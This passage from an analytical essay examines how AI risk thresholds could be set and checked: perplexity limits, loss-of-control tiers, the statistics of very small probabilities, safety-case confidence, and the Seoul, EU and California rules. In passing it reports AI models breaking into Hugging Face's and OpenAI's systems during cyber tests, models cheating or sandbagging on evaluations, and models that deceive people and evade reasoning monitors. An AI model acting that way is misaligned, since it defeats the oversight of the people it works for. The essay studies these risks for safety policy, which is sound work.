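The ratio is large partly because the old rate was close to zero, which makes even a modest improvement large in relative terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Averaged across both slopes, the fall since late 2022 is roughly 0.05 a year, and the recent rate is only about three times that.

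The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the flat stretch and sudden drop occurred because OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released a model in March that combined two years of delayed research. If so, the break is due more to OpenAI fixing a problem than to AI speeding up research, and it may not last. The break could also be a measurement error, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. METR has also suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which could explain why loss shows a break and the ECI doesn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR calls this a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

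### What a limit on perplexity would limit

Pachocki wants companies to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross each limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a definite milestone, such as having a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities once log-perplexity on OpenAI's text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. By the time anyone first uses such models, he wants companies to have safety cases for them and to have attacked those cases. He also admits that nobody knows what the capabilities will be and that companies may not be testing for them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

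That admission is the best argument for the proposal. A capability threshold works only if somebody has thought of the capability, whereas models that predict text better tend to perform better at many tasks, including ones that nobody has listed. But for the same reason, a level of perplexity can't correspond to any particular amount of risk. A developer would have to infer capabilities from perplexity and then harm from capabilities, while a capability threshold requires only the second inference.

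The first step is also unreliable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated them as equally advanced. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and called loss an excellent research tool, but described two drawbacks to using it as a limit. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

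Comparing companies is easier. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,950, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.51. Dividing by the number of characters instead would make their losses equal, and OpenAI's staff replied that such an adjustment was easy. The companies would still have to use the same test text, kept out of the models' training data but available to auditors.

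Cheating would be harder to prevent. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, suspects that a company could easily make a model worse at predicting the test text with little effect on the abilities the company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

OpenAI returned to the idea on 30 November. As ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes, OpenAI specified neither the first limit nor the evidence a company would need to go past it. The missing evidence requirement matters more, because companies could pick a reasonable first limit somewhat arbitrarily. The limit would only have to make them stop and produce a safety case. That safety case would still need its own objective, and low perplexity can't show that a model is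 safe.

### Counting small losses of control

OpenAI defines loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. There are no recorded catastrophes of this kind to count. Their absence is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because until recently models could not work alone for long, and each new generation has abilities that the past record doesn't cover.

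Smaller incidents do happen. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, links to OpenAI's report on a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July, during the same type of cyber test. A developer could use such incidents in a risk model of the form

yearly risk ≈ A × E × K,

where A is the number of serious unauthorised attempts that models make in a year, E is the chance that one escapes the safeguards, and K is the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. (This holds while the result is small.) Incident reports help with A, and if they record how far each attempt got, they help with E too. But they can't do much for K. Suppose models make 1,000 attempts a year and safeguards stop 99% of them. If K is one in a thousand, the yearly risk is 1%. If K is one in a hundred million, the risk is one in ten million.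 The ten escapes a year would look much the same in either case.

Incident counts can also fall because a company's models have become better at hiding what they do, even if they behave no better. Aviation doesn't have this problem, since engines can't deliberately hide their faults.

Behavioural tests can help to distinguish the two. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5, in which another AI system reviewed the model's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about its methods, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. A developer can use such evidence to judge how far to trust its other tests. However, the evidence depends on the model's reasoning being readable and honest. Pachocki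 expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve and become more aware of when companies are testing or training them.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control have this difficulty. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to. A Tier 2 model can do the work of an expert and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, the model is better than the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading human control. If testers find no evasion, the model may be harmless or at Tier 3. They can order a model to hide something and see whether they detect it, but this measures how well the model hides things when told to, not whether it would choose to.

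OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially, except where they concern AI self-improvement. It doesn't explain the exception, but a company can measure the results of self-improvement, such as models that improve faster, whereas successful deception leaves nothing to measure. Google DeepMind avoids having to detect deception by arguing that a model lacks the ability to scheme, but this argument will stop working once models pass the tests for that ability.

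### Objectives for the three domains

For biological weapons, the evidence supports capability thresholds, with a precautionary rule that a model counts as dangerous unless tests can rule that out. The wording of the thresholds needs work, however. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether Claude Opus 4.7 crossed even Anthropic's lower threshold. They also report that many models already give "significant help" towards novel weapons if the upper threshold is read literally. Tying each threshold to named stages of an attack would make it clearer and help researchers choose which trials to run. A developer could also publish a risk estimate, as long as it was clearly presented as expert judgement rather than measurement.

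A trigger based on the speed of progress is reasonable for automated AI research, but it should take effect when any one of several measures crosses its threshold. Loss and the ECI gave different results in 2026, and waiting for both would have meant ignoring a sevenfold acceleration while people argued about its cause. A factor of 2 seems a better trigger than a factor of 5, since a false alarm would only require a company to pause and write a safety case. The safety case would have to be a qualitative argument that people can still oversee the research, because nobody can yet say how much harm a given speed would cause.

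Of the three risks, loss of control supports the least precise objective. A developer can promise that its model won't evade oversight in a way that could lead to serious harm, and support this with limits on things it can measure, such as how often monitors miss sabotage that testers told a model to attempt. It should also publish its incidents and the number of hours its models worked, so that reviewers can calculate a rate. None of this gives a probability of catastrophe, and any such probability in a safety case would mostly reflect the developer's choice of K.

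## How much confidence a very small probability can carry

Suppose a developer publishes a probability anyway, claiming that its model has less than a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths, the limit that Buhl and colleagues gave their imaginary model. The developer could try to prove this by watching the model for long enough, or argue for it from what it knows about the model, its safeguards and its likely attackers. Engineers have tried both approaches with aircraft and nuclear plants, and their experience is not very encouraging.

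### Thirty million years without a disaster

Let p be the chance that the model causes such an event in any one year. If p is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, the developer needs a clean record so long that a model with that p would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

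The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For p = 10⁻⁷, the developer needs about 30 million years without a catastrophe. Four such years would rule out only yearly risks above 53%.

Running many copies of the model doesn't get around this, because the limit covers everything the model does in a year for all its users. A million copies that serve the public for a year together provide one year of evidence. To collect 30 million years of evidence, the developer would have to observe 30 million times as much use as the model gets in a year, including 30 million times as many attempts at terrorism.

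The rule also assumes that p stays the same, which is a poor assumption for AI. Each new version of a model may behave differently, and users keep finding ways to get more capability out of an old one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that companies often build products on a model that somebody else maintains and can change without notice. A strict reviewer would restart the count after every change.

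Failures are also not independent, because every copy of the model has the same weakness. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, thousands of people can use it on the same day. Even a very long record of ordinary use would provide little evidence about attackers, who look for inputs that ordinary users never type.

### Aircraft software and the limit of 10⁻⁹

Engineers ran into this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A system exactly at that limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still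 give only a very rough estimate of the failure probability.

The exception is a system that rarely receives an input. If it receives one a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of only 16 days. A public AI model answers a huge number of requests every day, so the exception does not apply to it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer updates a prior belief as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should expect an even chance of another t hours without one. To have even odds of 10⁹ failure-free hours, the observer must first see 10⁹ failure-free hours. An observer can conclude more from less testing only if they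 already had strong reasons to trust the system.

Littlewood and Strigini considered several arguments that draw those reasons from how developers build and repair a system, and all of them fell well short. Fixing every fault that turns up has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. When one command and control system was tested, nearly twelve times as much running time raised the average time to the next failure by a factor of less than four. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A company that patches jailbreaks as people report them would probably see the same diminishing returns, and any patch might introduce a new weakness.

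A good track record gives only limited confidence that the next product will be safe. If a development method has produced n safe products out of n, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the chance that the next product is safe is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh still has a one in twelve chance of being unsafe. The formula applies only if the developer built the eleventh model in much the same way as the others, which AI companies seldom do.

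Engineers have also tried redundancy. Suppose that three teams write separate versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹².

Assuming independent failures, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. Without independence, according to Butler and Finelli, the hourly figure could be as high as about 10⁻². They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of a filter and a monitor is also assuming independence,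 even though attackers choose inputs because they are hard.

Testing can't show whether the assumption holds at these rates. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

Aviation nevertheless has a numerical limit, which Littlewood and Strigini quote as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. This limit is less strict than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

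Aviation engineers work with the limit by treating physical failures and software faults separately. They calculate the chance of physical failures, because they can measure how quickly parts wear out and can keep backup parts electrically separate. The limit explicitly excluded software faults, for which developers follow practices that become stricter as the consequences of failure become worse. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on models for predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

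In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) criticise the aviation software standard of the time, DO-178B. In their paraphrase, which they admit some people called a caricature, the standard requires a very low failure probability, states that nobody can prove it, and then has the software certified by some other, insufficient method. They also complain that requirements have become stricter without matching progress in checking them. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant was allowed to fail at most once in 10⁷ demands, and for a newer British reactor design the limit was once in 10⁹.

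The aviation limit therefore works mainly as a design target. Engineers can use it to decide how many backups a system needs, but they can't show that the software meets it before the aircraft enters service. The best evidence comes later, from the combined record of many aircraft, and even a good record can end abruptly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met their requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. AI developers find it harder to collect such a record, because each flight is a separate trial of nearly the same design, whereas a widely used AI model gets one trial a year and may change several times in that time.

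### When the argument itself may be wrong

A developer who can't wait 30 million years has to rely on an argument, and the argument might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Let X stand for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then

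P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a developer calculates a yearly risk of 10⁻⁷, there is a 1% chance that its argument is unsound, and the risk in that case would be 10⁻³. The total is

10⁻⁷ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is about 100 times what the developer calculated. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the developer added safeguards and got its calculated risk down to 10⁻⁹, the total would fall only from 10.1 in a million to 10.0 in a million. It would do far better to spend the money on checking the argument, since halving the chance of a mistake would roughly halve the total.

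This kind of doubt is much worse than the statistical kind. After 30 million years without an incident, the true rate might still be a little above 10⁻⁷, but it could hardly be 10⁻⁶, because a model with that rate would have about a one in ten trillion chance of going that long without one. An argument doesn't limit the error in this way, so if the developer has overlooked a route to harm, the true risk could be thousands of times the developer's estimate.

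Assuming a 1% chance of a mistake seems generous to the developer, because a safety case for an AI model draws on much less settled science than the fields in which Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people get things wrong. One statistical analysis suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1–2% of cases, although lives depend on getting the dose right. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

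One example is a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, which some people worried might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

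The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be here to do the calculation if the Earth had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected figure was even lower, below 10⁻¹², so the mistake was harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider started. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist said in conversation that the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider was less than 10⁻⁴⁰, though it is hard to believe that anyone has ever been that sure of an argument.

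Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed argument can also overstate a risk. When an estimate is already close to zero, however, the true probability can be much higher but only slightly lower. They also apply this reasoning to their own argument. If it had a 90% chance of being wrong, a report's estimate of 10⁻⁹, which they would otherwise revise to 10⁻⁶, should still rise to about 10⁻⁷.

The weakest part of the calculation is the risk if the argument fails, which I set at 10⁻³ only for illustration.

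Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of harm if the safety argument is wrong. For a collider it might be tiny, since a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make the physics dangerous. An AI developer has less reason to assume it is tiny, because some people will be trying to cause the harm that the argument is supposed to rule out.

### Putting a number on confidence

If an argument can fail, a safety case should presumably state how likely the argument is to be right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried to work this out for a case about cyber attacks. It distinguishes the probability in a claim from confidence in the claim, and compares confidence to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have come true 19 times out of 20.

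In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, the developer first builds a logically complete argument, then looks for "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt any part of it, and then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The developer calculates a probability only after making that decision.

Barrett and colleagues did the calculation for one small part of the case, a claim that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. They made up the confidence values to show how the method works:

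| What has to be true | Confidence in the evidence | Confidence that the evidence applies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The model goes offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| There are no delays between these steps | – | 0.8 |

Multiplying all seven values gives a confidence of about 0.17, assuming they are independent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts (0.4, 0.2 and so on) and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower limit even if the doubts are related. Here they add up to 1.5, so the lower limit is zero.

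To reach 95% confidence in this one claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. A case with 70 parts would need 99.93% in each. Barrett and colleagues think such levels would be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about the future. Even 95% confidence would be far too low to support a limit of 10⁻⁷. If the risk were 10⁻³ when the claim was false, the 5% chance of that would bring the total risk to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 500 times the limit.

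The method also lowers the score for every assumption a developer writes down, so a thorough case can look worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments to correct for this, but each adjustment is another judgement that a reviewer has to trust.

It is also unclear where the confidence values should come from. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to act as experts and revise their answers over several rounds. The copies judged seven of eight doubts about the cyber case to be between 62% and 73% likely to be valid. Repeating the exercise ten times gave similar results, so the method is reproducible, but the results could still be wrong. The researchers found the method better calibrated than a public forecasting site on a selected set of questions, though they call this finding preliminary and would use human experts for now.

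Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and one had a positive view. They conclude, like Bloomfield and Rushby, that the absolute values mean little and that developers should use them for comparisons. In the example, answering the doubt about detection (some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks) would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while answering a doubt about whether managers would shut the model down would raise it only to 0.20. Even a developer that trusts neither number should probably work on detection first.

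They still recommend assessing confidence, because looking for doubts improves the case, and they want people from outside the company to do some of this work. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. For decision-makers, they suggest a one-page picture that rates the evidence, the reasoning and the level of expert agreement separately, next to any number. This seems better than a single percentage because an executive can see which part is weak.

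### A risk score of 0.18

Some numbers in safety cases do not measure risk. Lee and colleagues illustrate statistical reasoning with an invented company that has developed a new AI system for analysing processes. The company uses tests and field data to estimate the system's risk score at 0.18, and considers the system acceptable because this is below its risk threshold of 0.25.

Lee and colleagues don't define the harm that the 0.18 score refers to, how bad it is, or the period the score covers. Without those, a reader can't compare the score with any other risk or check it against what happens later. A company should not use a system that has a 0.18 chance of killing somebody each year, but the same chance of mislabeling a document may not matter to anyone.

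The score may not even rise and fall with the danger. Suppose it is the average of five ratings between 0 and 1, one of which is for poor documentation. The company could lower its score from 0.28 to 0.18 and pass by cutting that rating from 0.5 to 0, although its system would be just as dangerous. A verbal objective such as "does not pose unacceptable risk" is also vague, but its vagueness is easier to notice than the score's.

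The example only briefly illustrates a type of reasoning, and Lee and colleagues recognize the wider problem. They reviewed 112 studies and found that safety cases for AI often fail to specify what would count as acceptable. A company that copied the example would have the same problem, even though its safety case would include a number.

### Which numbers hold up

The need to make a decision can justify using a rough probability estimate, but not claiming that the estimate proves the risk is below 10⁻⁷. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the usual defence of rough estimates. It rightly argues that risk managers often have to extract imprecise and contested probabilities from expert opinion, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice.

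A developer can be more honest by publishing a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷ and the developer's experts consider 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ equally likely. The middle value is ten times the limit, but the average is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, more than 200 times the limit, because the highest value accounts for most of it. Reviewers should therefore ask mainly about the top of the range. Ranges are still a sound way to report uncertainty despite the objections, though they will usually show that the developer has not met a very low limit.

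A developer can partly guard against error by using a pessimistic value for every step, which gives a conservative bound. But Ord and colleagues warn that pessimistic inputs do not protect against a wrong theory, a missing step or an arithmetic error. A bound is more convincing when it is loose and the argument is short. If at most 20 groups a year attempt an attack and each has at most a one in 10,000 chance of success, the yearly risk is at most 2 × 10⁻³. If there is a 1% chance that this reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is one in 100, the possible error adds only about 10⁻⁴. The same addition would be about 1,000 times larger than a bound of 10⁻⁷.

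Several separate arguments can support a stronger claim than one long argument. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer might argue both that its model can't help much with a weapon and that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried to use it for one. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 in 10,000. If the risk in that case were 10⁻³, the possibility of both being wrong would add 10⁻⁷ to the total risk, which is still the whole allowance. The arguments would not be independent if both relied on the same testers to find out what the model can do.

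Comparison with a baseline works well for common failures. Lee and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, they report an inconsistency of 2.8% between the model and a human, compared with 3.0% between two humans. A trial can measure this kind of agreement, although agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right. For catastrophes, comparison takes even more data than testing against an absolute limit. A developer would need about 18 ÷ p years of experience with each model, where p is the old model's annual risk, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new model is twice as dangerous. If p is 10⁻⁷, that is 180 million years.

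Butler and Finelli saw only two options for software, relaxing the requirement until tests could verify it or giving up on measuring it, and found neither very appealing. Relaxing the limit on catastrophes does not help much by itself, since even a yearly limit of one in 1,000 would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe to demonstrate. But a developer can set limits on failures that testers can produce on purpose. To show that a monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 sabotage attempts, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. The attempts have to be varied, because 3,000 versions of the same trick provide little more evidence than one.

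Cheap computing has made large tests like this easier. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that engineers could simulate far more operation than in the 1990s, so the main doubts had become whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testers would recognise a failure. Developers can also choose safeguards that are easy to test. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend using few enough interacting parts for engineers to analyse. For example, a switch that cuts a model off from the internet is much easier to assess than a second AI model used to detect bad intentions.

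Of all the replies, the most defensible is to set limits on failures that testers can observe and give honest ranges for everything else. Littlewood and Strigini reject any universal cut-off, such as 10⁻⁴, below which numbers become meaningless. They would rather have a developer state its confidence in each claim, and let the evidence for that system determine how strong the claim and the confidence can be. If the evidence can't support the limit that people want, they think deciding what risk to accept is a social and political choice, and that nobody should overstate the technical evidence to avoid making it.

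## Who sets the acceptable level of risk and whether it binds developers

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk from their models is acceptable. They also estimate that risk themselves, and they lose money if the estimate is too high to allow a model's release.

### Excuses afterwards and low estimates beforehand

Koessler and colleagues see a developer's conflict of interest as a reason both for and against risk limits. A company that has spent a year building a model will want to call the model's risk acceptable, whatever the estimate. A limit published in advance makes that harder, but the company can still revise the estimate. Estimates of AI risk depend on so many uncertain judgements that staff can usually find defensible reasons for a lower figure, and the calculation then gives the result "an added veneer of plausibility".

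A model that exceeds the risk limit can pass even if nobody lies. Suppose a model's true risk is three times the limit, and about a third of all estimates are wrong by more than a factor of ten. A single estimate would then fall below the limit about 32% of the time. If the company commissions five independent estimates and relies on the lowest, the model has an 85% chance of passing.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. A company could also split the risk into steps and have a different group estimate each one. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much the model helps with planning and another how much it helps with acquiring materials. No group would know whether the total was over the limit. This should help, but it wouldn't remove a bias the groups share. If five groups each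 lower their estimate by 20%, the combined estimate falls by about two thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A company could also borrow a safeguard from medical trials by registering its method in advance and publishing every estimate it commissions.

Companies under the same pressure can weaken a qualitative standard more easily. A company that has promised only "acceptable" risk doesn't need a low risk estimate, because it can reinterpret "acceptable".

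Capability thresholds are better at binding developers when a model is tested. If a model's true score is ten points above the cut-off and the test has a standard error of five points, the model has only about a 2% chance of scoring below the cut-off by luck, and about an 11% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. Outsiders can also repeat the test. But testers can stop before they have drawn out a model's full capabilities, and managers can pick a test that makes the model look safer or can raise the cut-off. This is easier when the company has never explained how the cut-off relates to harm.

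This is a reason to use a risk limit to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Staff still have to guess when they convert the limit into a test score, and some guesses will suit the developer better than others. But they can do this before anyone knows which model the threshold will delay, so they will feel less pressure than staff who have to estimate risk a week before a launch.

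### The value choices inside a limit

Even with an honest risk estimate, someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries have set limits in three main ways. Some looked at the risks people already take, for example by driving. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use the same limit of a one-in-a-million chance per year of an individual dying. A few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

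The first two methods are hard to apply to AI. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas a person who dies from an engineered virus may never have used the model that helped to make it. Copying a risk level from elsewhere requires an industry with comparable benefits, and Koessler and colleagues doubt that one exists. They think regulators may need to do a cost-benefit analysis, which few have attempted.

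For such an analysis, somebody first has to decide which harms count, how to compare deaths with discrimination or disinformation, and how much weight to give future generations. The distribution of harm may matter as well as the total, but a single limit on expected deaths would not account for it. American oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

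The benefits are no easier to measure. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit society should get for each expected death, based on aviation, and they measured benefit by company revenue. This method would give odd results for AI. If the ratio were $1 billion per death, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would be allowed to cause 20 expected deaths a year, or 40 if its revenue doubled. A free model that helped scientists cure a disease would be allowed none, because it would bring in no revenue.

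Whether a regulator requires a safeguard can depend on how it treats uncertainty about the risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, which is one expected death a year. A safeguard that halved the risk for $50 million a year would cost $100 million per death prevented, and a regulator who valued a life at $10 million might not insist on it. But if the true risk could be ten times higher, the safeguard might cost only $10 million per death prevented, and the regulator might then require it. Both calculations use the same evidence, so whether the company must buy the safeguard depends on whether the regulator would rather risk wasting $50 million a year or risk leaving out a safeguard that was needed.

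### Why regulators should choose, and why companies already do

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds but say little about why. The obvious reason is that most of the people who would die in a disaster are not the company's shareholders or customers and have no say in its decisions, but they can at least vote for the government that appoints the regulator. A regulator can also consult the public, as American nuclear regulators did on their safety goals, and can apply the same limit to every company, so that a cautious company doesn't lose business to the others.

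Koessler and colleagues point out that companies understand what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might want to misuse the models and which targets are vulnerable. A risk estimate needs both kinds of information, which weakens the common objection that only developers have the expertise to set limits. Regulators would still need more technical staff than most of them have.

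The best argument for letting companies set limits in the meantime is that they already do so implicitly whenever they release a model. Koessler and colleagues want them to experiment with explicit limits now, to leave time for a proper debate before the risks grow. Explicit limits would let outsiders see what the companies have chosen and object to it.

If regulators mostly copy existing limits, as they have elsewhere, the first company to publish one may end up setting it for everyone. A lower-stakes start would be limits that trigger scrutiny instead of an automatic ban. In one option Koessler and colleagues describe, a company whose estimate exceeded the limit would have to notify its board or the regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. The company would have somewhat less reason to push its estimate down, because a high one would not necessarily end the project.

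### The Seoul commitments

Governments have so far let companies set the acceptable level of risk. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other risk factors. People should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company should explain how it chose its thresholds.

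The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are in one respect the strictest rules that companies have accepted, because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below the threshold. But the commitments are voluntary, and companies may change their approach if they explain why publicly. Governments have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government.

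At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's announcement. This work was to include agreeing on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards. The EU, California and New York have since written rules for frontier AI, but none of those rules contains a shared threshold.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's rules are more demanding. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer may show that it complies with the Act in another way.

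Before putting a model on the market, a company that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It must also define measurable tiers for each risk, based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The tiers may also use estimates of risk or measures of how the model tends to behave. The company may proceed only if it judges each risk and the overall risk to be acceptable.

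The Code requires both capability thresholds and risk estimates, but the estimates don't have to be numerical. One of its examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The Code lets companies set the acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both reach that estimate and follow the Code, even if one released its model and the other held its model back.

The Code does require companies to defend their choice. A company must explain why staying within its tiers keeps the risk acceptable, a step that developers usually leave out when they argue from test scores. It must also include a safety margin for weak testing, later gains in capability, and safeguards that attackers get around, though the Code doesn't fix the size of the margin. In its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, the company must justify accepting the risk and list the foreseeable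 conditions under which the justification would fail. OpenAI's promise to record the same two things closely follows this rule.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sees timing as the main protection. Companies choose their own risk tolerance, but they must do so in advance, so they can't adjust it when a release decision comes up. However, a company can update its framework if it explains and records the changes, and the Code's rules on updates set no waiting period before the next release. A company could therefore still change its tolerance shortly before a release, though it could not hide the change for long, because the AI Office would receive the new version within five business days of the company confirming it.

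The duties under the Act have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were to begin a year later, including powers to demand access to a model or recall it. Under the Code, the Commission would use these powers against a company for inadequate reasoning rather than for exceeding an official risk figure.

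### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires less of developers. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a framework that describes how they define capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they respond to the results. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model.

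The developer chooses the thresholds. The law makes the developer's own framework binding but doesn't forbid the release of a model that crosses the thresholds. If a large developer breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, so the embarrassment would probably matter more than the money.

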